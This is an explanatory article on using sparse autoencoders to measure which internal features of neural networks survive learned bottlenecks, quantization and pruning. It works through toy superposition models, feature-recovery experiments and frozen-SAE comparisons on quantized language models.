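# Using sparse autoencoders to measure which features survive a bottleneck

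## Bottlenecks, features and what it means to lose one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret a single feature, such as one for French text or one for mentions of a dog. A learned bottleneck is a part of a network that passes a representation through a smaller space. This reduces the compute needed to run the model but may discard information. Researchers can look for what was lost by using SAEs to list the features present before and after the bottleneck and comparing the two lists.

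SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. But few studies have used SAEs on both sides of a true learned bottleneck. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as models with pruned or rounded weights, different layers of one model, and repeated SAE training on the same data.

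### Activations, features and superposition

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers at every layer. This list is called the activation vector, and its length is the width of the layer.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in such vectors, whether or not any SAE has found it. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it.

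Most work with SAEs assumes that features correspond to directions. If feature i has value fᵢ on some input and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is roughly

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It is an approximation, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on features whose geometry is more complicated than a single line.

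A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than m features by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in the space grows exponentially with m. Measuring a feature along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because few of them are active together.

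The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features are stored in one number. Let each feature be on (value 1) with probability p, independently of the other, and store h = f₁ − f₂. A reader that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is wrong only when both features are on, because h is then 0. The share of each feature's variance that this reader accounts for is R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear reader has an R² of at most 0.5, however rare the features are.

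A bottleneck that halves the width of a vector doesn't necessarily halve the number of features in it. It may pack them more tightly, and then how many count as left depends on the method used to read them.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An ordinary autoencoder squeezes a vector into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. An SAE expands the vector into many more numbers but forces nearly all of them to be zero. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

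z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction and z the long sparse code. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by λ.

Gao and colleagues used TopK instead of an L1 penalty to get sparsity. Their encoder is z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The L1 penalty also shrinks every positive activation toward zero. TopK avoids this shrinkage and sets the number of active entries directly.

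Each entry of z is a latent. A latent has an activation on every input and a decoder direction, the column of W_dec that it adds to the reconstruction when active. Some latents are dead, meaning they never activate. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and they reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million. A raw count of latents is therefore a poor measure of how many features an activation contains.

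Many authors use "feature" for the latent itself. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of SAEs as tools of discovery, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably depending on context. A before-and-after comparison has to distinguish latents from features, because the loss function rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so a latent need not match a feature. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, yet reveal no structure. Real SAEs have milder failures: one latent may correspond to several narrower ones in another dictionary (splitting), or a general latent may stay inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role (absorption). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability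 in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, conclude that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

### Learned bottlenecks

A learned bottleneck is a trained component that passes a representation through fewer dimensions, fewer tokens or a restricted code. The before-activations are the vectors that enter the bottleneck, and the after-activations are the vectors that leave it, recorded on the same inputs.

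Multi-head latent attention narrows the dimensions. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model keeps a key (for finding a relevant token) and a value (the content to fetch) for every earlier token in each of its attention heads, and this key-value cache grows with the text. Multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, computes one short vector c from the token's activation h and rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from it:

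c = W_down h,  k = W_upK c,  v = W_upV c

With n heads of d_h numbers each, storage per token falls from 2·n·d_h numbers to the length of c (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents*). In the configuration that *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes, c has 512 channels. The literature calls c a latent vector, but "compressed vector" avoids confusion with the latents of an SAE. The design is common in large open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, who documents model architectures, lists DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 among the models that use it, and his *LLM Architecture Gallery* adds GLM-5.4, dated 23 November 2026.

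The model carries information about a token's position in a separate key, which it computes directly from h rather than through c. This key has 64 channels in the same configuration. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained probes on a small model of this kind and found that c carried little information about position. The model still had that information in the separate key, so a feature's absence from c does not show that the model has lost it.

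A connector converts the grid of vectors that a vision encoder produces from an image into vectors of the width that a language model takes as input. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied three connectors in *Lost in Embeddings*. The last column of the table below gives the count of numbers after the connector divided by the count before it.

| Model | Before (vectors × width) | After (vectors × width) | Ratio of totals |
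|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.70 |

The LLaVA connector does not narrow anything, so it is not a bottleneck in the sense used here, though it can still distort what passes through it. The other two make each vector wider and the sequence shorter.

Memory tokens take the place of a long text. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), a model receives an extra "gist" token after its instructions, and a modified attention mask stops all later tokens from attending to the instructions themselves, so whatever the model still needs from them has to pass through the gist token. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder that pools each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector, which the main model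 reads in place of the text. *FlexComp* (2026) compresses up to 510 tokens of text into one memory token. Activations before and after this kind of bottleneck no longer pair one to one, because a single vector after it corresponds to a whole block before it. Anyone comparing features must first decide how to pool the block.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and weight quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Unlike a bottleneck, neither narrows a channel. They change how a layer computes its activation vector but not the vector's length. The measurement problem is still the same, because a researcher has two sets of activations on the same inputs and wants to know which features appear in both. Equal widths make this easier, since the same SAE can be used on both sets. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), for example, keeps the SAE, the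 tokens and the layer fixed and changes only the model's weights. However, such studies measure damage to a model, and their results apply to a trained bottleneck only by analogy, because training lets the rest of the network adapt to the bottleneck, while a model pruned or quantized without retraining has had no chance to adapt.

### Three senses of loss

Suppose a latent for French text fires before a bottleneck and nothing resembling it fires afterwards. At least three different things may have happened.

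The information may be gone, as in an example from Shi and colleagues with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If all three are on with equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero. The vector is also zero when none of them is on, so no reader of any kind can tell the two inputs apart.

The information may also be present in a form that a simple reader cannot extract, as with the two features stored in one number. There, a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a known property from activations) would make a feature look badly degraded, while a reader with one ReLU step recovers it almost fully. An SAE's encoder is also a reader of limited power, because it is a linear map followed by ReLU or TopK. Its failure to find a feature therefore depends on the encoder as well as the activation.

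Finally, the feature may still be perfectly readable, but the model may have stopped using it. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from models with compressed key-value caches. At compression levels where the models hallucinated heavily, linear probes on the hidden states could still recover the type of the correct answer (a person, a location). The hidden states still held this information, but compression had broken the model's route for retrieving it.

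These senses correspond to separate levels on a scale of claims that Shi and colleagues propose: that a feature is statistically encoded, that a stated class of readers can recover it to a stated accuracy, and that intervening on it changes behaviour. An SAE comparison provides direct evidence about the second level. A positive finding also establishes the first, since a latent could not track French text after compression unless the information had come through. A negative finding establishes much less, and neither finding shows whether the model uses the feature.

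### The data processing inequality and why reading can get easier

Information theory puts a limit on what any bottleneck can do. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y disappear, on average, for someone who sees X. The data processing inequality holds that computing on data cannot raise this quantity. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

If X is the activation before the bottleneck, Z = t(X) is the activation after it, and F is the value of a feature, then the data processing inequality gives I(Z;F) ≤ I(X;F). The bottleneck can preserve or lose information about the feature, but it cannot add any.

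The inequality requires Z to depend on the input only through X. In multi-head latent attention, the compressed vector meets this condition, but the full input to later layers does not, because it also includes information from a separate positional key. Pruned and quantized models do not meet the condition because they compute their activations from the input text with altered weights, not from the original model's activations. Neither model's activation is a function of the other's, so the compressed model could carry more information about some feature at a given layer than the original does.

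With a bit budget, the limit turns into a minimum error rate. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive one for compressed context: if a model must answer a question Q with one of |Y| possible answers from a memory of B bits, and B is less than the task requires, its error probability is at least

(H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

If a model has to pick among 1,024 equally likely answers (10 bits) using a 4-bit memory, it must be wrong at least half the time. Real bottlenecks are rarely that tight for any one feature. A 512-channel vector at 8 bits per channel holds up to 4,096 bits, and a yes-or-no feature needs only one. Lack of capacity alone therefore rarely explains why a single feature disappears. Usually, training has used the capacity for something else, or the feature is still there but hard to read.

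Ease of reading obeys different rules. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the all-powerful observer of Shannon's theory with one limited to a chosen family V of predictors. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

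I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, it reduces to R² times the variance of Y, which is close to what a linear probe measures. The data processing inequality fails for restricted families. Xu and colleagues use decryption as their example. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains the apparent conflict by noting that this sort of processing only makes existing information more usable.

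A purely linear *bottleneck* cannot make a feature easier to read for the best possible linear reader, because that reader could already include the same linear map. Any improvement must come from a nonlinear step inside the bottleneck or from a reader that falls short of the best. Distance between vectors is one such imperfect reader. Li and colleagues used it to test the three connectors, searching a set of bird photographs for another picture of the same species. For Qwen2.5-VL, the nearest neighbour was correct 4.23% of the time before the connector and 10.65% after it. For LLaVA, accuracy fell from 8.34% to 6.16%. A TopK SAE is also an imperfect reader. It keeps only k latents per input, so if compression removes some strong features, weaker ones can take their place. A latent that appears only after the bottleneck is therefore not evidence that the bottleneck created a feature.

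### Designs for the comparison

Studies count a latent as surviving if it has a counterpart after compression that meets a stated threshold on a stated similarity measure. They use three main methods to look for that counterpart.

- **One frozen SAE:** a researcher trains an SAE on one condition, applies it unchanged to the other, and checks whether the same latents respond to the same inputs.
- **Two separately trained SAEs:** each side gets its own dictionary, and the researcher matches latents across the two by their directions or activations, a test that Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, ran alongside the frozen one on compressed stores of activations.
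- **One joint dictionary:** a crosscoder learns a single sparse code for both sides with a separate decoder for each, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, so that a latent with a near-zero decoder direction on the far side is a candidate for loss.

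## Toy models in which the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so a researcher who compares SAEs before and after a bottleneck cannot check the result. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features, trains a small network to pass them through a narrow layer, and can then tell from the weights which ones survived.

### The compression model

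Most of this work uses a model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its input x is a list of n feature values (not an activation vector, as in the SAE equations). A matrix W turns x into a vector h of only m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix turns h back into n readings:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x serves as the before-activation and h as the after-activation. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in h. If wᵢ has length about 1, the layer represents the feature, and if it has length about 0, training dropped the feature.

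Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real task would suffer if the network lost feature i.

Without the ReLU, this model can at best keep the m most important features and drop the rest, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the model with the ReLU to put five features into two dimensions, and the result depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it held four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it held all five, arranged as a pentagon.

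The loss explains why. Suppose that feature i is on at value 1 and everything else is off. The error on that input is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The term before the plus sign is small if feature i has a full-length direction. The sum after it is the interference with features that are off. In the linear model, any overlap between two directions adds to this sum. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive overlaps too. So as long as features arrive one at a time, the layer can hold extra ones without adding interference if their directions point away from each other. Inputs with several active features do cause some interference, but at S = 0.95, when one feature is on, any particular other feature is on only 5% of the time.

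A model switches abruptly between keeping and dropping a feature. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally common features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The pentagon stretched a little at first. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with the rarer feature at zero. A modest change in how often a feature occurs in the training data can determine whether a bottleneck represents it.

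### Three features in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Take b = 0 and

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−½, √3/2),  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three features have unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two vectors is −½. Before the ReLU, the reading for each feature is therefore its own value minus half the sum of the other two values.

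| Input x | Compressed vector h | Wᵀh | Output x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model reconstructs a single active feature exactly. When two features are active at equal strength, it reconstructs each at half strength, and when all three are, they cancel and the output is zero. If two features are active at unequal strengths, the weaker one can disappear. For example, the input (1, 0.4, 0) produces the output (0.8, 0, 0).

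The decoder causes the half-strength readings. If at most two features can be on at once, only one set of feature values can produce each h, and a decoder that searched for the sparsest combination of directions would recover both features in full. The cancellation does lose information, because W maps (1, 1, 1) to zero and adding the same amount to all three features therefore leaves h unchanged. For example, the inputs (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0) produce the same h, so no decoder can distinguish them.

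This bottleneck loses one combination of the three features rather than any single feature, so whether a feature survives depends on which others are active. All three would survive on a test set where they always occur alone, and none would survive on one where they always occur together at equal strength. The survival rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the bottleneck.

By contrast, a bottleneck with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0, 0) discards feature 3. Features 1 and 2 are recovered exactly on every input, but feature 3 never is, so it counts as lost whichever test inputs are used.

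Training favours the triangle when features are sparse. Let each feature be on, at value 1, with probability p, independently of the others. Discarding feature 3 gives an expected squared error of p. The triangle gives an error of ½ when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, which comes to

3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

At p = 0.05 that loss is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for discarding a feature, and the triangle has the lower loss until p reaches about 0.46. Shi and colleagues find the same pattern for two features stored in one number, where the loss is 2p² for sharing the number and p for dropping one feature. If real features are as sparse as this, a bottleneck will often damage many of them a little on a few inputs, which a yes-or-no count of surviving features describes badly.

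### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

Reading W gives an advantage that nobody has with a real network. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether SAEs could find the features in h without using W.

The toy model had 32 features, 8 dimensions, a sparsity of 0.95 and importances of 0.9ⁱ, so the least important feature carried about 4% of the weight of the most important. The set-up did not specify how many features to drop, but training shrank the columns of the 10 least important almost to zero, and the model represented the other 22.

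Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on h, using three seeds for each setting. A represented feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with its column. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

| SAE | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
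|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

TopK with k = 4 recovered every represented feature with every seed. With k = 13, the reconstruction error was 34 times lower, but the SAE recovered almost none of the features. The average input has only 1.6 active features (5% of 32), so 13 latents is far more than needed, and the extra ones probably reduce the error without matching any feature.

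Bal doesn't give a chance level for these rates, but it can be calculated. In eight dimensions, a random direction has about a 1 in 1,060 chance of having an absolute cosine of 0.90 or more with a given feature. A dictionary of 128 random directions would therefore "recover" about 11% of the features, and the k = 13 SAE did no better.

In this experiment, choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error selects the worst dictionary. A before-and-after comparison using SAEs chosen this way would count about 20 of the 22 features that the bottleneck kept as destroyed.

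### Bal's causal tests

A decoder direction in the right place doesn't guarantee that the latent activates when the feature is present, because activation depends on the encoder. Bal therefore tested each of the 22 matches by intervention, in two ways:

- **Ablation:** on inputs where only feature i is on, set the matched latent to zero and see how far the model's output for feature i falls.
- **Steering:** on inputs where feature i is off, force the matched latent on and see how far the output for feature i rises.

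In both tests, Bal divided the change in the target output by the average change in the other outputs, and called the ratio specificity. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changed the target output about as much as it changed the others on average.

For the k = 4 SAE, the median ablation specificity was 169. For the k = 13 SAE it was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was on. The paper's abstract reports this failure for up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. That can't be right, because the body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold, and a recovery rate of 11% means that only two or three features were recovered in total. Most of the 17 were poor matches, so their inactivity is not surprising.

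Bal later repeated the experiment with software settings that make each run exactly reproducible, which also led training to different weights. The results of this second run are more informative:

| | TopK, k = 4 | TopK, k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never activates | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

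The k = 13 SAE recovered two or three features in the first run and 18 in the second, although the designs of the toy model and the SAE had not changed. The qualitative finding held up across both runs, as Bal emphasises, but a difference this large is a good reason to distrust any survival rate from a single training run.

The two silent latents in the k = 4 SAE had absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 with the features they matched. One of them was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, which point in nearly opposite directions in h (cosine −0.9998). It activated on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because the encoder passes only positive values. Forcing it to a negative value still raised the model's output for feature 8, with a specificity of 310, one of the highest in the study. The other silent latent and all three in the k = 13 SAE were silent for the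 same reason.

Bal concludes that claims about decoder geometry and encoder behaviour are separate, and that better SAE training cannot remove this kind of failure. The first conclusion seems right, but the failure owes at least as much to the use of absolute cosines. An SAE latent can only add positive multiples of its direction, so it cannot represent a feature that points the other way, and a signed cosine of −0.9997 would have ruled out the match. In a before-and-after comparison, matching on absolute cosine would suggest that the SAE had found feature 8 when no latent responded to it, while watching the matched latent would suggest that the bottleneck had lost a feature that is still there. Keeping the sign avoids the false match. Running the encoder once on inputs that contain the feature takes little compute and can catch silent latents of any kind.

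All these tests presented one feature at a time, which is the easy case, as the triangle shows. Bal did not test inputs with several features on together.

### Counting how many features a layer holds

A different approach gives up on identifying features and asks only how many there are. With W in hand this looks simple, but even then the choice of measure matters. Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that feature i has to itself as

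Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, ½ for each member of an opposite pair and ⅔ for each corner of the triangle. When Bal trained a model with 160 features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity, every feature had a D of about 0.08, which was low enough for the analysis to flag all 160 as possibly dropped. In fact the columns were longer than usual, with an average squared length of 1.40, and the model reconstructed its inputs well. Each feature overlapped slightly with a great many others. The measure can also fail the other way, since a column of almost zero length can have a D of 1. Anyone who wants to know whether a feature is gone has to look at the length of its column as well.

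For networks where W is unknown, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count based on SAE activations. They run an SAE over many inputs, add up the activation of each latent, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons N measures superposition:

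F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F / N

If three latents share the activation equally, F is 3. A perfect SAE on the triangle would therefore give ψ = 3/2. The paper interprets F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so a ψ above 1 means the layer has compressed them with some loss.

F gives less weight to latents that activate rarely or weakly, so it can be lower than the number of latents in use. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, but four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6. A drop in F across a bottleneck might mean that features disappeared, or only that the layer uses the same features less evenly. F can also stay the same when the features have changed.

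Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They computed reference values from the toy models' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the compressed activations and computed the measure again from the SAEs. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed when they applied it to the SAEs. The test shows that the SAE version rises and falls with the superposition visible in W, but not that F equals the number of features that someone could read back from h.

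F also depends on the size of the dictionary. On a small network trained to compute parities (whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones), F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, which the authors attribute to splitting. They recommend comparing values of F only between SAEs with the same configuration, and not treating any value as absolute.

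One of their experiments comes close to a before-and-after study of a learned bottleneck. They took transformers whose weights encode a known program, either reversing a short sequence or sorting it, and trained a matrix to compress the models' internal activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The uncompressed reversal model used 45 dimensions but had an F of only about 12, and the sorting model had an F of about 10. Narrowing the reversal model raised ψ from about 0.3 towards 1. Beyond that point the models did not pack features more tightly, so F fell along with the width, and then accuracy collapsed. They suggest that this happens because these programs use much the same features on every input, which leaves none of the sparsity that superposition depends on. If that is right, two bottlenecks of the same width can differ greatly in how much they lose, depending on how sparse the incoming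 features are.

Their other results, most of which they describe as exploratory, show how many things besides a bottleneck can move the count:

- Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, cut F by up to half. The authors suggest that each feature then has to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.
- In a network learning addition modulo 53, F fell sharply at the moment when the network went from memorising its training examples to generalising.
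- Training image classifiers on inputs altered to fool them roughly doubled F in some two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% in ten-class ones. Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition had predicted a reduction throughout.
- In an early layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents activated at least sometimes, but F was 5,600. (A figure caption in the same paper puts the peak for this layer at 10,000.)

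### What toy models cannot settle

Toy models are more useful for ruling out a bad method than for validating a good one, because they are an easy test. Their features are single directions by construction, and the researcher knows all of them. If an SAE fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere, but an SAE that succeeds may still fail on a real network. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi and colleagues make the same point about synthetic data in general, noting that a recovery rate applies to the process that generated the data and may not carry over to others. On some larger synthetic datasets, SAEs recover only a small fraction of the features.

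The toy set-up is also easier than a real network because x, the activation before the bottleneck, is already a clean list of features, so only h needs an SAE. In a real network, the vector that enters the bottleneck is in superposition too, so the researcher has to estimate both lists of features, with errors in each.

Real features are often correlated, while the standard toy model draws them independently. Elhage and colleagues tested some simple correlations. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions, which let them share a dimension without interfering. Features that always occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there was not. When space was tighter still, they merged. For two such features a and b, the layer kept only their sum, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference. With three pairs of features in two dimensions,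 all six features stayed separate when each was active on less than about 5% of inputs, and all three pairs merged when each feature was active on more than about 25%.

A merged pair of features doesn't fit the categories of survival and loss. Suppose features a and b each had a latent before the bottleneck, and a single latent for their sum replaces both after it. If their strengths vary independently with equal variance, the new latent has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of the old ones on inputs where the pair is active. Both features then count as surviving if the correlation threshold is below 0.71, and as lost if it is above.

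Some features also form hierarchies. Every input about a poodle is also about a dog, so the poodle feature never occurs without the dog feature. SAEs trained on such features are prone to absorption, and a dog latent could stop activating on poodles after compression simply because the second SAE divided the features among its latents differently. Neither the triangle nor Bal's model contains a hierarchy, so neither can show how often this would be mistaken for the loss of a feature.

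Not every feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions. An SAE has to cover a curve with separate latents, each covering a short stretch. If a bottleneck bends or shrinks the curve, many of those latents may lose their counterparts even though the quantity is still easy to read.

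The toy loss rewards the model for reconstructing every feature, weighted by an importance the researcher chooses. A bottleneck inside a language model is instead usually trained to improve the model's final output, so it may discard a feature that later layers don't need or can get by another route, such as the separate positional key in multi-head latent attention. Toy experiments show that importance and sparsity determine which features a narrow layer keeps, but nobody knows the importance of a real feature in advance.

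## One frozen SAE applied before and after compression

The simplest before-and-after test for a real network is to train an SAE on the original activations, freeze it, and run it on both the original and compressed activations. Each latent is the same unit before and after compression, so there is no need to match latents between two dictionaries, and differences between SAE training runs cannot affect the comparison.

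### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Run the original model on a fixed set of tokens and record the activations at one place in the network.
2. Run the compressed version on the same tokens and record the activations at the same place.
3. Pass both sets of activations through the same SAE encoder, which gives every latent two activations for every token.
4. For each latent, compute the correlation between the two across all tokens.

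The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If uₜ is the latent's activation on token t before compression, vₜ its activation afterwards, and ū and v̄ the averages over all tokens, then

c = Σₜ(uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / √( Σₜ(uₜ − ū)² · Σₜ(vₜ − v̄)² )

A latent counts as surviving if c is above a cut-off, most often 0.9. To see how strict that is, suppose compression simply adds independent noise to the latent's activation. Then

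c = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / original variance)

and c = 0.9 means that the noise has a standard deviation 48% as large as the latent's own. At c = 0.5 it is 173% as large. A surviving latent can therefore be fairly noisy. It can also be much weaker than before, because Pearson correlation ignores overall strength. If compression halves a latent's activation on every token, c is still 1, although later layers receive half the signal.

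An SAE's encoder is a set of directions in one space, so the comparison is valid only if the activations before and after compression both lie in that space. Equal width is not enough, because two separately trained models can use the same coordinate for unrelated things. Pruned and quantized models normally meet the condition because they keep the original model's coordinates. A bottleneck meets it if it expands its code back into the original coordinates. Multi-head latent attention does not, because neither the compressed vector nor the rebuilt keys and values lie in the original activation's space. An image connector doesn't either, because its input and output belong to different networks.

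### Cutting 768 numbers to 256

Most frozen-SAE studies compress a model's weights, but Yeung also tried two real reductions in width. Yeung reduced the activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small from 768 dimensions to 256, expanded them back to 768, and ran an SAE trained on the original activations on the result. One reduction used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, and the other used a random projection. With PCA, 37.2% of active latents kept a correlation above 0.9, compared with only 4.6% with the random projection.

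Projecting from 768 dimensions onto a random 256-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a third of any direction's squared length, so nearly every latent loses most of its signal. PCA preserves the latents whose directions lie mainly in the high-variance subspace it keeps.

The number of bits is an equally poor predictor of how many latents survive. When Yeung stored each number in 4 bits with a single scale for the whole vector, 36.7% of latents survived. A few channels had much larger values than the rest and used up most of the available levels. A version that standardized each channel and rotated the vector before rounding preserved 100.0% of latents in the same space.

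These figures do not predict what a trained bottleneck would keep, since neither reduction takes account of what later layers need.

Yeung also tested whether the SAE was necessary. Over 15 conditions, plain distance between the original and compressed vectors ranked the methods almost exactly as the frozen SAE did. Both rankings agreed closely with the number of latents that reappeared when Yeung retrained an SAE on the compressed data (rank correlations of 0.979 for distance and 0.982 for the frozen SAE). Distance is therefore enough to find which of several compressions does the least damage, but the SAE also shows which latents changed.

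### Quantized language models

Duan's *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* gives the most detailed frozen-SAE results. It applies public SAEs to the residual stream of two language models, at layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

Duan rounded the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers to b bits. In each output channel, the largest absolute weight sets a step size s, and every weight moves to the nearest multiple of s:

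s = max|W| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Ŵ = s · round(W / s)

A weight can take about 255 different values at 8 bits and about 15 at 4 bits. The inputs were 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. Duan counted only latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 5,688 of 32,768 for Pythia and 7,144 of 16,384 for Gemma. The study therefore does not cover rarer latents.

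A latent counted as surviving if c was above 0.9, degraded if c was from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if c was below 0.5. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Weights | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | 0.0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | +2.6% |
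| 7 bits | 86.3% | 0.0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0.0% | −5.6% |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0.0% | +4.0% |
| 5 bits | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
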